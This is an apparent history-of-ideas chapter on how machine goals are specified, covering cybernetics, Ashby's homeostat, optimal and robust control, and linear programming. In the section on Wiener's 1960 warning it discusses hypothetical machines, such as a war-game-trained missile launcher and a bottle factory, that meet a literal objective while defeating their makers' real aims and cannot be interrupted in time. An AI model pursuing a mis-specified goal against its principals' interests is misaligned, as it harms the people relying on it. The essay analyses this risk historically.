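Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), this time without Bigelow. By their own account, Taylor had objected to almost everything in the 1943 paper. In one of their examples, quoted in *The Things We Do*, a car chases a man, and they asked what difference it makes to the analysis whether a human driver or mechanical controls steer it. Taylor thought the difference was crucial, because for him a purpose required a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. His account has the advantage of covering someone who searches a drawer for matches that aren't there, since no signal from the matches can be guiding her hand.

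Feedback lets an observer test for a goal by interfering with a thing's motion, which is a better test than waiting to see where it stops. A torpedo turns when the ship it is following changes course, whereas the boulder rolls on as before if he moves the wall. Rosenblueth and Wiener were therefore right that torpedoes and boulders differ in more than how we describe them. But the same test supports Taylor on a point that matters more here. In the Second World War, Allied ships towed noisemakers to draw off German torpedoes that steered by sound. A torpedo that chased a noisemaker was working as built, and an observer who experimented with it would conclude that its goal was loud noise. He could not learn from watching the torpedo that the navy's goal was to sink ships.

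William Powers, who wanted psychologists to take up control theory, found a version of this mistake in their laboratories. In a typical tracking experiment, a volunteer moves a control to keep a cursor on a mark, and the experimenter records the distance between cursor and mark as the error. But that distance is an error only if the volunteer wants the cursor on the mark. She could just as easily hold it an inch to the left, as a pilot who wants to lose height may hold the artificial horizon off centre. The experimenter would then have to stop and persuade her to adopt his target.

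Powers traced the confusion partly to a diagram in *Cybernetics*, in which the set point enters from outside under the label "input". Engineers draw it that way because a person will set the device. Psychologists mistook this input for a sensory stimulus. Powers argued that processes inside a living organism determine its set point, and that nobody outside has direct access to it.

This makes the target internal but does not explain where it comes from. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* reports that Walter Cannon, the physiologist who gave the name *homeostasis* to the body's way of keeping its internal conditions steady, had already noticed that demands on the body can change the value it seeks. In a fever, for example, the body defends a higher temperature than usual. Some process is adjusting the set point, which raises the question of what that process's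 own target is.

### Ashby's homeostat

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, tried to trace the targets back to survival. He started from a problem about learning, which he illustrated with an engine driver. The driver closes the throttle by bending his elbow, but if he crosses to the other side of the cab, bending his elbow opens it. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) used the example to argue that whether a movement of a nerve or muscle is correct depends on what everything else is doing. A designer therefore can't make a machine adaptable by fixing the right response of each part in advance. Ashby wanted a machine that could detect its own faults, unlike a thermostat with crossed wires, which heats the room more as the room gets hotter.

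Ashby built one in 1948 and called it the homeostat. It had four connected units, each with a magnetic needle whose position affected the others. While all the needles stayed near the centre, the connections stayed as they were. If a needle swung past a limit, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had chosen at random, and kept switching until the needle returned and stayed. The four switches together allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. If an experimenter reversed one of the connections by hand, the needles swung out and the switches kept moving until they reached a combination that held the needles near the centre with the wire reversed. The editors' introduction to Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* compares this random resetting to mutation in evolution.

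The needles stood for what Ashby called *essential variables*, the quantities an organism has to keep within limits if it is to stay alive. Di Paolo (2006) gives body temperature, blood sugar and oxygen intake as examples in a university lecture. Ashby made the link to survival exact in a passage that *Cybernetics : Regulation In Biological Systems*, an online discussion, reproduces. Let M₁, …, Mₖ be all the states in which a mouse is alive, and let C be some operation on it, such as a meeting with a cat. The mouse is certain to survive if

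C(M₁), …, C(Mₖ) all belong to {M₁, …, Mₖ}

This is also the definition of a stable set, one that a system never leaves once it is inside. Ashby could therefore apply what he knew about stability to survival.

The homeostat finds its own settings, which no ordinary thermostat can do, so its designer doesn't have to specify which way it should push, how hard, or what it should do when the wiring changes. But Ashby decided how far a needle could swing before the switch moved, and the machine had no means of changing that limit.

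Ashby thought that natural selection, rather than an engineer, had set an animal's limits, and that a species' goals are whatever selection has driven it to. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a web page about his work, reports that he credited the genes with supplying the mechanism that adapts, and that in 1962 he denied that anything truly organises itself. The animal's goal is therefore still exogenous to the search, but no person chooses it. Natural selection has no intentions for the animal to fall short of, so Taylor's worry about smuggled human purposes applies much less to a mouse than to a torpedo.

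Survival is also a poor guide to what many animals do, let alone people. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies, and its essential variables fail in the process. Selection favours leaving descendants, and staying alive often helps with that, but not always. A hunger striker knowingly lets her blood sugar fall. Ashby's scheme also doesn't rank the states within the limits, so it can't explain why a well-fed, warm and healthy person gets up to practise the violin. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist who built mechanical tortoises, compared the homeostat to a cat or dog by the fire that stirs only when disturbed, finds a comfortable position and goes back to sleep.

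The lack of a ranking also makes the search harder. The homeostat's limits only separate settings that work from settings that don't, so a near miss registers the same as a complete failure and can't guide the search. If a machine had twenty parts, each with an even chance of settling on any trial, and all twenty had to settle on the same trial, it would need about a million trials on average. Ashby gave much of the rest of his book to systems whose parts don't all affect one another at once.

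### Wiener's warning

A householder whose thermostat leaves her cold turns it up. She forms a second feedback loop around the first, with her own comfort as the measured value, which is why a crude set point usually does little harm. In December 1959, Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago about machines that act too fast for anyone to correct them this way, and *Science* published a version of it in May 1960.

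In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine's makers can't always step in and change its course. Many people, he complained, thought they could, because they believed that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that adjusted its own play from experience and, after ten to twenty hours, could beat the man who wrote it. Its maker could in principle work out why it made each move, but perhaps not until long after the game. "Human action is a feedback action", Wiener wrote, and it fails without timely information. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient whose muscles are sound but who can't stand because he can't feel the position of his legs.

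He then described what could happen if such a machine had the wrong goal. Military planners might want a learning machine to decide when to launch missiles. They would have to train it on war games, because gathering enough experience from real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity first. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its survival.

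Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man uses a talisman to wish for £200. Soon afterwards an official from his son's factory brings him £200 in consolation for his son's death in the machinery.

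These goals fail in different ways. The factory is told to maximise, so no number of bottles is enough. A set point of 10,000 bottles a day would have ruined the owner more slowly, and a target for the stock in his warehouse might not have ruined him at all. The wish for £200 is already a target, and the talisman meets it exactly. The harm is to other things the man cared about but didn't mention, and had probably never thought of as part of his wish. Replacing a maximum with a modest target therefore removes the danger of endless production, but not the danger of leaving out something that matters.

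Wiener wrote that anyone who starts a machine that people can't effectively interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the "purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A reader could take this as a demand for better goals, or as a reason to keep machines interruptible. Wiener doesn't explain how anyone could be sure of a goal in advance, and his examples suggest how hard it would be. They are all imaginary except the checkers program, whose goal was never in doubt. They show that a machine can do exactly what someone asked and still ruin him, but not how often this would happen.

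### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the checkers program and answered Wiener in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage of his reply. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote. It has no will, and nothing comes out of it that nobody put in, except when it malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have are those "of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that it derives from these by rules the programmer also wrote.

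Samuel was right about where his program's goal came from, and Wiener more or less agrees in *God and Golem, Inc* (preface dated 1963). He defines learning as a change in a system's method that tends to improve its performance by "a certain criterion of merit". For a game, that criterion is winning. The checkers program could learn how much weight to give to keeping its pieces or to moving freely, but it couldn't learn to prefer a draw to a win.

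Samuel's reply is a good answer to the fear that a machine will develop ambitions of its own, which Wiener had encouraged a little by comparing intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters. It doesn't answer the bottle factory example, where the owner goes bankrupt because the factory carries out his instruction, and the machine needs no will of its own for that to happen. Samuel wrote that the intentions are the programmer's "as specified in advance", but this specification was what worried Wiener, since what a person specifies in advance may not be what he wants.

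"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" also has two meanings. Samuel was right if it means that the program and its experience together determine every move, and Wiener had no need to deny that. But if it means that the programmer knows what will come out, it is false, since Samuel lost at checkers to his own program. The distinction matters most for the subsidiary intentions, because a programmer can write every rule for deriving them and still not foresee which ones a long calculation will produce.

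Samuel had reason to find the worry remote, because the rules of checkers define winning, so what he could specify was also what he wanted. The owner of a bottle factory has no such rules and has to work out for himself what to ask for.

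## From squared error to optimal control

Like the factory owner, engineers who built automatic devices before the Second World War had to specify what they wanted, but their problem was milder because a list of requirements was usually enough. By 1960 control theorists could compute the best possible controller for a wide class of machines if someone first reduced the requirements to a single number.

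### Requirements without a ranking

A *servomechanism* uses feedback to make a heavy load follow a low-power signal. On a warship, an operator turns a handwheel and a 200-ton gun turret turns to match. In the opening chapter of James, Nichols and Phillips's *Theory of Servomechanisms* (1947), Ivan Getting listed what a specification might contain. The drive for a gun director, the instrument that tracks the target, might have to swing it round at 60° a second, follow a target at up to 20° a second, and still move smoothly at 0.01° a second. Other requirements limited the error at given target speeds or the looseness of the gears.

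Stability was usually the first requirement, because an unstable automatic steering system could make a ship overshoot its heading in ever wider swings. In 1932 Harry Nyquist of Bell Labs published a test for whether a feedback loop is stable. As Bissell explains in *A History of Automatic Control*, engineers could apply the test to measurements of a device without equations for it, and could see how close a stable loop was to instability. Nyquist's colleague Hendrik Bode measured this closeness with two numbers. The *gain margin* is how much stronger the loop's correction can become before the loop becomes unstable, and the *phase margin* is how much further the correction can lag.

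Such a list gave no way to choose between a quicker device and a steadier one if both met it. This rarely mattered before the war, when, by Getting's account, engineers used any mechanism adequate for the job. (Some engineers later returned to lists and designed by inequalities.) It began to matter with anti-aircraft radar, because the echo from an aircraft fades irregularly. An antenna drive that responds quickly follows the fading as well as the aircraft, while a slower drive filters out the fading but loses an aircraft that dodges.

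Getting wanted the best compromise that a given kind of mechanism could achieve. He disliked the common practice of specifying a servo's response at two frequencies but not its stability after a large disturbance. Engineers who worked this way had built servos that met the specification but were so unstable at high frequencies that they were almost useless.

### Reasons for squaring the error

In 1943 Albert Hall and Ralph Phillips, working separately at MIT, ranked servos by their *root-mean-square error*. This is the square root of the average squared error over time, and the best servo has the lowest value. Getting used this measure mainly because it "lends itself to mathematical analysis". The slope of e² is 2e, so finding the minimum often requires only linear equations. The measure also let a designer account for noise if he knew its strength at each frequency.

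Getting thought root-mean-square error was clearly the wrong measure for some problems, including his own. Suppose one gun misses by 5 metres on each of five shots, and another misses by 1 metre four times and by 20 metres once. The root-mean-square miss is 5 metres for the first gun and 9 metres for the second. If a shell has to pass within 2 metres to bring down an aircraft, the second gun succeeds four times and the first never does. Getting preferred a few wild shots to consistent misses that were too wide to be effective, but he knew of no better working criterion.

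Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805 for calculating the orbits of comets. According to *The Method of Least Squares*, a collection of sources, the method was easy to apply but had no theoretical foundation. Carl Friedrich Gauss supplied one in 1809 by assuming that the average of several measurements is the most probable value of the quantity measured. In 1823 he gave another justification, which assumed that the importance of an error grows as its square, and critics accused him of assuming what he needed to prove.

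Carl Friedrich Gauss compared estimation to a game in which a player can lose but never win, and said that the loss assigned to each error is a matter of convention. He chose the square of the error because it was simple, and thought that Pierre-Simon Laplace's choice, the absolute size of the error, was no less arbitrary. The choice affects the estimate. If three measurements of a length give 1, 2 and 9, the estimate with the smallest total squared error is 4, their average, while the estimate with the smallest total absolute error is 2, the middle value.

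The statistician Abraham Wald left this choice open. His 1939 paper treated estimating a quantity and testing a hypothesis as cases of one general decision problem, according to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*. In this problem, someone states how bad each possible decision would be under each possible truth. Statisticians now call this a *loss function*. A battery maker, for example, might put the loss from scrapping a good batch at £200 and from shipping a bad one at £5,000. Wald held that statistics can't settle these figures because they depend on what the investigation is for, so his theory explicitly treats the objective as exogenous.

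Wiener's wartime method for separating a signal from noise kept squared error as the quantity to minimize. As Graham and Lathrop (1953) describe it in *Synthesis of "Optimum" Transient Response*, the designer supplies the strength of the signal and the noise at each frequency, and the method gives an explicit formula for the filter with the lowest root-mean-square error.

Seymour Sherman later found a better reason than convenience for using squared error. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965) cites his 1958 result that, when signals follow a Gaussian distribution, Wiener's predictor is also best by any other measure that rises with the size of the error and treats errors in both directions alike. Using squared error therefore does no harm for such signals. But an aircraft that flies straight and then swerves may not produce Gaussian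 signals, and Sherman's result doesn't help a designer decide how much fuel or wear a smaller error is worth.

### Eight measures of one response

Graham and Lathrop, who worked for the US Air Force, thought that engineers had no practical definition of the best response to a sudden change. They compared eight measures on a standard case. Someone moves the set point by one unit, and the error e starts at 1 and then follows

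e″ + 2ζe′ + e = 0

where ζ, the *damping ratio*, is for the designer to choose. At ζ = 0 the device swings back and forth for ever, and at ζ = 1 it approaches the new position without overshooting. Most engineers considered about 0.7 best. Five of the measures, with abs(e) for the size of the error regardless of its sign, selected these values:

| Measure to minimise | Damping ratio selected |
|---|---|
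| ∫ e dt | 0 |
| ∫ t·e dt | 0 |
| ∫ e² dt | 0.5 |
| ∫ abs(e) dt | about 0.7 |
| ∫ t·abs(e) dt | about 0.7 |

The first measure equals 2ζ, so it is lowest for a device that never settles. An overshoot makes e negative, which lowers the total as if the overshoot were a benefit. The second measure fails in the same way. Graham and Lathrop rejected both, and set aside three other, more complicated measures that looked promising but were too hard to compute.

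Squared error is ζ + 1/(4ζ), which is lowest at ζ = 0.5, where it equals 1. At ζ = 0.7 it is 1.06, only 6% higher. But the device overshoots by 16% at ζ = 0.5 and by 5% at ζ = 0.7, so squared error barely distinguishes two responses that an engineer would find very different. Keviczky and Bokor, in *Arbitrary Pole-Placement in the LQ Control Paradigm*, recall that factories rejected regulators that minimised squared error because they overshot by 20 to 25%.

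Graham and Lathrop recommended the last measure in the table, which multiplies the size of the error by the time since the change. A large error at the start, which is unavoidable, adds little to the total, while a small one that persists eventually adds a lot. Of the measures in the table, this one also distinguished good designs from mediocre ones most clearly in more complicated devices, where engineers had no equivalent of 0.7 to guide them. For one class of servo, the measure kept improving as the damping rose, so Graham and Lathrop stopped at 1.6, where further gains were negligible.

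They still called the measure arbitrary, and described the good responses it selected as a "fortunate phenomenon of engineering science". Their test was partly circular, because they judged each measure by whether it led to the damping that engineers already liked. This seems a reasonable way to extend engineers' existing judgement from simple devices to complicated ones.

### From an index to a controller

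All eight measures depend only on error. A motor has a maximum speed and force, and a design that reduces error by requiring more than the motor can deliver will fail. George Newton of MIT made such limits part of the problem. His obituary in IEEE Control Systems Magazine describes the 1957 textbook he wrote with Leonard Gould and James Kaiser as the first workable treatment of control as constrained optimisation. A designer could minimise squared error while keeping the squared demand on the motor below a limit. A Lagrange multiplier turns that limit into a penalty, which the designer adds to the squared error. The weight on the penalty then has a physical justification, because a weaker motor needs a larger weight.

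Control engineers call the resulting total a *performance index*. The simplest example is a trolley that should stop at a mark. Let x be its distance from the mark in metres and u its speed, which the controller sets directly, so that dx/dt = u. The index to minimise is

J = ∫ (q·x² + r·u²) dt

from now into the indefinite future. The weight q penalises distance from the mark, and r penalises effort.

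Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, solved such problems by working backwards from the future. His *dynamic programming* uses the fact that, whatever the first move is, the remaining moves must be the best ones from wherever it leads. Let V(x) be the lowest total penalty still to come from position x. While the trolley follows the best rule, the penalty it incurs each instant equals the fall in V, and any other speed does no better:

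0 = minimum over u of [q·x² + r·u² + V′(x)·u]

Doubling the starting distance doubles the best speeds and so quadruples every penalty, which means that V(x) = P·x² for some number P. The bracket is then lowest when u = −(P/r)·x, and substituting this back gives P² = qr. The best rule is therefore

u = −√(q/r)·x

If the weights q and r are equal, a trolley one metre from the mark starts back at 1 metre a second and covers nine-tenths of the distance in 2.3 seconds. If q is 100 times r, the *gain*, the number that multiplies x, rises from 1 to 10, so the trolley starts back at 10 metres a second and takes 0.23 seconds to cover the same nine-tenths.

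In Moscow, Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues developed a different method in the 1950s, the *maximum principle*. It attaches a changing price p to the trolley's position, and requires the controller to choose, at every moment, the u that minimises

q·x² + r·u² + p·u

while p changes at the rate −2q·x. For the trolley this gives the same rule as Bellman's method, with p = 2P·x. Its great advantage is that it copes well with strict limits. Take a sled that has to travel a fixed distance and stop, using engines of limited force. If the index is time, the best plan is full thrust to the halfway point and full braking after it. If the index is fuel and there is time to spare, the sled should thrust briefly, coast, and brake briefly. The principle finds either plan but can't help anyone choose between time and fuel.

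Rudolf Kalman's *linear-quadratic regulator* (1960) extended the trolley's solution to machines with many variables. He described a machine by its *state*, the set of numbers, such as positions and velocities, that determine its future behaviour for any given controls. If the state changes linearly and the index is a sum of squares, the best control is a fixed set of gains multiplied by the state. The *Riccati equation*, a matrix version of P² = qr, gives the gains.

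Bernhard and Deschamps (2017) recount in *Kalman on dynamics and control* that Kalman dated the modern form of the problem to Wiener and Hall in about 1943. Earlier solutions were awkward to compute, particularly for machines with several controls, but a digital computer could solve Kalman's equations directly. Engineers on the Apollo programme used the equations almost at once, through a package called the Automatic Synthesis Program.

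### Kalman's inverse problem

Kalman recognized that the choice of an index was open to objection. In 1964 he reversed the usual problem by asking which indices, if any, make a given controller optimal. Obermayer and Muckler quote him as hoping to find properties that all optimal controllers share, which would distinguish them from controllers that aren't optimal in any sense.

Every positive gain passes the test for the trolley. A gain of k is optimal if q is k² times r, so a gain of 3 is optimal if q is 9 times r. An engineer who says that his trolley has an optimal controller therefore tells the client only that it moves towards the mark at a speed proportional to the distance. To learn whether a controller with a gain of 3 is good, the client would have to ask why an error of a metre is as bad as a speed of 3 metres a second, rather than 1 or 10.

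With more complicated machines the word has some content. Kalman considered machines with one control, a linear model and a state that the controller can measure completely. He showed that a stable controller is optimal for some quadratic index if and only if feedback reduces the effect of variations in the machine's components. In mathematical form, if L is the factor by which a signal at frequency ω changes on one trip round the loop, the condition is

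abs(1 + L) ≥ 1 at every frequency

For the trolley, L = k/(iω), so abs(1 + L)² = 1 + k²/ω², which is above 1 whatever the gain. Other machines can fail this condition. The property is worth having, but it concerns the controller's tolerance of faulty parts, whereas a client who hears "optimal" probably thinks the controller does what he wants.

Keviczky and Bokor give an example of a control rule that is not optimal for any positive weights on x² and u², where x is the error and u is the control input. A machine returns to its mark without help, following dx/dt = −2x + u, and a designer wants it to return half as fast. The rule u = x does this, but it uses effort to make the error last longer, so leaving the machine alone would reduce both penalties.

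The designer can still make the rule u = x optimal by allowing a term that multiplies x by u. The index 5x² − 4xu + u² does this because it equals x² + (u − 2x)², and the second term is smallest when the controller pushes away from the mark, with u = 2x. More generally, any stable rule u = Kx is optimal for the index ∫ (u − Kx)² dt, which is zero when the controller follows the rule and positive when it doesn't. But this index doesn't explain the controller's behaviour, just as the extra motive that Stigler and Becker could always add to a shopper's list doesn't explain the shopper's.

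Obermayer and Muckler wanted to apply the inverse problem to people. They assumed that a trained pilot optimises some index and tried to calculate it from mathematical models of how pilots steer, but their results were inconclusive. A 1960 study by Leonard, which they cite, found that trained operators often came close to the lowest squared error that human limitations allow. The exception was a simulated chase in an F-80 jet, where the subject's error in roll was high because he concentrated on pitch and controlled the ailerons loosely. He had other priorities than minimising that error, much as Powers's volunteer might hold the cursor an inch from the mark. Computer scientists later revived the inverse problem as a way for machines to learn what people want.

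### Adjusting the weights

Once engineers had Kalman's computer program, they could try an index, look at the response, change the weights and try again. Reynolds and Rynaski admitted in 1963 that they used the index partly as a "cut-and-try" parameter. They wrote, in a passage that Obermayer and Muckler quote, that "the real criterion of performance is judgment", which the engineer applies while trying out weights. These engineers adjusted the objective until Kalman's method produced a controller they judged to be good, although the method is supposed to start from an objective and derive the controller from it.

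This is still normal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats choosing the weights as a central question in designing a regulator. *Eigendecomposition Parameterization of Penalty Matrices for Enhanced Control Design* (2025) says that aerospace engineers start with a simple set of weights and tune them by trial and error.

Some designers start from *Bryson's rule*, which *Modeling and Simulation of an Active Car Suspension* (2025) uses to set the weights for a car's suspension. The designer decides the largest acceptable value of each variable and makes its weight 1 divided by the square of that value. If the trolley may be up to 0.1 metres from its mark and move at up to 2 metres a second, then q = 100 and r = 0.25. The ratio q/r is 400, so the gain is 20, and at the largest acceptable distance the controller commands the largest acceptable speed. An engineer could have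 chosen that gain without optimisation, but with many variables the optimisation determines how each control should respond to all of them together.

The rule bases the weights on limits that a client can understand, but those limits don't determine how to trade one variable against another within them. *Model-Based Trailer-Sway Suppression for Autonomous Passenger Vehicles* (2026) instead gives a reason for each weight. It assigns 20 to heading error and 25 to lane-position error so that together they make lane keeping the second priority. This reason explains the order of priorities better than it explains the specific values.

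Weights can also depend on the machine. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) gives the example of a damaged actuator, the part that carries out the controller's commands. An engineer who knew about the damage would raise the penalty on using that part, even though the machine's purpose hadn't changed. The weights therefore combine what the client wants with what the designer knows about the equipment, and nobody could set them before choosing the equipment. This failure of separability makes the index look more like a means of tuning the controller than a statement of purpose.

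The weights are useful for tuning, though. A regulator with six state variables and one control has six gains to set, and six weight ratios if each variable has its own weight, so the index doesn't reduce the number of choices. But an engineer who adjusts the gains directly can easily make the machine unstable. If he adjusts positive weights instead, every setting gives a stable controller, provided the machine is controllable and its model is accurate.

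Some researchers use another algorithm to adjust the weights. *An Algebraic Method for Optimizing the State, Control, and Terminal State Weight* (2026) cites designs that used genetic algorithms and an artificial bee colony algorithm to find them. Such a search needs its own objective, which may well be the old list of speed, overshoot and settling time.

### Objections to a single index

Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Columbia, attacked the whole approach in a 1958 editorial called "What Is Optimal?" He thought his colleagues had begun "to make a fetish of optimality" since Wiener's work on filters. In a passage that Systems, Man & Cybernetics (2015) quotes, he warned that people place too much confidence in a system that is "optimal by definition". Ranking designs by one criterion ignores all the others that matter, and Zadeh doubted that this was more sensible than the less sophisticated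 methods engineers had used before Wiener.

Zadeh suggested giving each design several scores instead of one, and returned to the idea in *Optimality and non-scalar-valued performance criteria* (1963). Suppose design A settles in 2 seconds and overshoots by 5%, B settles in 1.5 seconds and overshoots by 16%, and C settles in 2.5 seconds and overshoots by 20%. A and B each beat C on both scores, so an engineer can discard C without deciding how much speed matters relative to overshoot, but has to decide that to choose between A and B. Zadeh accepted this, and had written in 1958 that a rule for identifying a set of good designs might be the most anyone could reasonably expect.

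This is more honest than a single score when nobody has settled the trade-off, but the client needs one controller. In practice, Zadeh's proposal is close to cut-and-try. If a design minimises a weighted sum of the scores, with positive weights, no other design can beat it on every score, so an engineer who varies the weights is exploring Zadeh's set of good designs. He may miss some, since there can be good designs that no weighted sum selects. He still has to choose the trade-off himself, and the final weights only record that choice.

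Other critics objected that the optimal controllers didn't work. Rosenbrock and McMorran (1971), in *Good, bad, or optimal?*, concluded that using quadratic indices to hold an industrial plant near a steady state is usually not feasible, and can have serious defects where it is. One obstacle is that Kalman's regulator needs the whole state. Obermayer and Muckler had pointed out that this often means measuring quantities such as the rate of change of an acceleration, which few plants have sensors for.

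Kalman's condition requires feedback to reduce the effect of variations at every frequency. Real motors and sensors respond late to fast signals, however, and a correction that arrives late enough increases the variation it was meant to reduce. A controller that satisfies the condition in a model without these delays can therefore violate it when installed in a factory.

If the controller can measure the whole state, the regulator is guaranteed to stay stable despite large errors in the motor's force. Suppose the machine drifts away from its mark when left alone, following dx/dt = a·x + u with a positive. The optimal gain is a + √(a² + q/r), which is always more than 2a, and the machine is stable as long as the gain it actually receives exceeds a. The motor could therefore deliver half the force the designer expected, or any larger amount, and the machine would still return to its mark. Michael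 Safonov and Michael Athans extended this result in 1977 to machines with many variables.

Where sensors measure only part of the state, engineers estimate the rest with Kalman's filter, also published in 1960, and apply the optimal gains to the estimates. The combination is optimal for a quadratic index with Gaussian noise, and many hoped that it kept the guarantee. John Doyle's short 1978 paper "Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators" showed that the combination has no guaranteed stability margins.

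His proof is an example with two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

Here w is a random disturbance, and the controller sees only x₁, with some noise. The index penalises q·(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller has gains of f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter has gains of d = 2 + √(4 + s), where s is the strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise. Now suppose the motor delivers m times what the controller asks for. The machine can be stable only if

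1 + (1 − m)·f·d > 0, and
f + d − 4 + 2(m − 1)·f·d > 0

If q and s are both 60, then f and d are both 10, and the machine is stable only if m is between 0.92 and 1.01. A motor just over 1% stronger than the designer assumed makes it unstable. As q and s grow, the range shrinks towards zero.

Doyle's example shows that optimality doesn't guarantee stability margins. It doesn't show that every such regulator is fragile, and an engineer can check the margins of any particular one. The index covers error, effort and random noise, but it is calculated as if the model were exactly right, so giving up performance to protect against a faulty model would only worsen the score. The engineers who used lists before the war had explicitly asked for a stability margin.

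The mathematician Rozanov (1975), in *On Optimality Criteria*, expected more robust solutions to start from new and more flexible criteria of optimality, and this is roughly what happened. In 1981 George Zames proposed minimising the worst case over a range of disturbances instead of the average, and others developed the idea into *robust control*. The designer states how far the real machine may differ from the model and looks for a controller that performs acceptably across that range. In 1989 Doyle, Keith Glover, Pramod Khargonekar and Bruce Francis showed that a designer could still use the earlier method for a central version of the problem, solving two Riccati equations much like those in Kalman's theory.

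The new index needs as much care as the old one. Suppose something pushes the trolley off course, so that dx/dt = u + w, and the designer wants the lowest possible ratio of the total penalty to the total squared disturbance, ∫ w² dt, in the worst case. For a gain of k this ratio is

r + q/k²

With every weight set to 1, the criterion is 2 for a gain of 1 and 1.01 for a gain of 10. It keeps falling as the gain rises, so a designer who minimised it alone would choose an infinite gain, which no motor can supply. To prevent this, the designer has to add a penalty for responding to sensor noise, or for moving the controls too quickly, and decide how large to make it.

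## How linear programming replaced planning rules with an objective function

In 1946, planners in the US Air Force had a long list of requirements for a plan but no number by which to rank the plans that met them. Designers of servomechanisms had been in roughly the same position before the war. George Dantzig, a mathematician who had spent the war at the Pentagon planning with desk calculators, introduced a number for ranking plans in 1947. His method became known as *linear programming* because "program" was the military's word for a schedule of training, supply and deployment.

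### Ground rules at the Pentagon

Dantzig had just finished his doctorate and wanted an academic job. To keep him, his colleagues challenged him to mechanise planning, so the Air Force could work out more quickly what to train, ship and deploy at each stage. He built a model from *activities*, such as training a pilot, each of which uses up some items and produces others in fixed proportions. By late 1946 the model could show whether a plan was possible, but it had no objective function for judging how good the plan was. Planners chose among the possible plans by "ad hoc ground rules issued by those in authority", as Dantzig recalled in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* (1981).

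Planners had too many possible plans to compare them all. Dantzig illustrated this with the problem of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to do it, and a computer that had checked a billion of them every second since the big bang would have covered only a tiny fraction. So planners relied on an experienced leader, who issued rules to narrow the choice.

Dantzig first tried to add such rules to his model, according to interview extracts that the website PHPSimplex reproduces. He soon gave this up, and by mid-1947 he had decided that the objective must be explicit. He thought ground rules confuse means with ends. He wrote that a military commander who is asked what the goal is will say it is to win the war. If pressed, a Navy man will say the way to win is to build battleships, and an Air Force general will say it is to build a great fleet of bombers. Building bombers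 then becomes the goal and leads to further rules about how to build them, which people also mistake for goals.

This is a strong argument against a rule like "build bombers", which gives a planner no reason to stop when there are more bombers than crews. It is a weaker argument for a linear objective function, which needs a value for every activity that matters to the goal. The goal of winning the war doesn't determine what the five-hundredth bomber is worth. An officer has to decide that, probably by relying on the same experience that produced the rules.

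Dantzig also claimed that before linear programming it was "not meaningful" to state general goals explicitly, since nobody could work out which plan best served them. He changed this to "not practical" in *Linear Programming*, a retelling first published in 1991. The new wording is easier to defend, because a planner who can't search every plan can still use a stated goal to choose between two of them. The retelling also describes a "total lack of interest in optimization prior to 1947", but Hall and Phillips were already ranking servos by root-mean-square error in 1943.

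Cottle (2024), a former student of Dantzig, writes in the National Academy of Sciences memoir *George B. Dantzig* that it is a mistake to credit Dantzig with the concept of an objective function, which was new only to military planning. Cottle notes that the Jesuit priests Roger Boscovich and Christopher Maire published a method in 1757 for fitting data with the smallest total absolute error, and that this method is equivalent to a version of Dantzig's technique. Dantzig himself had already used a linear objective in his doctoral thesis on statistics.

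Dantzig and his colleague Marshall Wood went through the ground rules one by one and found that they could rewrite almost all of them in the form of a linear program. Most presumably became constraints, so the commanders' judgement stayed in the problem.

### A bakery with two scarce resources

A bakery has 10 hours of oven time and 16 kilograms of flour a day. A cake takes an hour and 2 kilograms, and a loaf takes an hour and 1 kilogram. If the baker makes x cakes and y loaves, the limits are

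x + y ≤ 10
2x + y ≤ 16

and neither x nor y can be negative. In whole cakes and loaves, 60 plans meet these limits. The baker could choose one by a ground rule. "Bread first" gives 10 loaves, "as many cakes as possible" gives 8 cakes, and "waste nothing" gives 6 cakes and 4 loaves, which use all the flour and all the oven time.

Suppose instead that she wants to maximise profit, and that a cake earns £3 and a loaf £2. Her objective function is 3x + 2y. Dantzig's *simplex method* starts at one corner of the set of possible plans and keeps moving to a neighbouring corner that gives a higher profit. Starting from no baking at all, it adds cakes until the flour runs out, at 8 cakes and £24. It then replaces cakes with loaves. Two loaves use as much flour as one cake, so each replacement loses £3 and gains £4. After two replacements the oven is full, with 6 cakes and 4 loaves earning £26. Another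 loaf would now take the oven time of one cake and reduce profit by £1, so the method stops.

The best plan depends on how much a loaf is worth. During a bread shortage, a town council that ran the bakery might count a loaf as worth two cakes, which would make the objective x + 2y. If the profit on bread fell to £1, the objective would be 3x + y.

| Objective to maximise | Cakes | Loaves | Total | Implied price of an oven hour | Implied price of a kilogram of flour |
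|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x + 2y | 6 | 4 | 26 | 1 | 1 |
| x + 2y | 0 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 3x + y | 8 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 1.5 |

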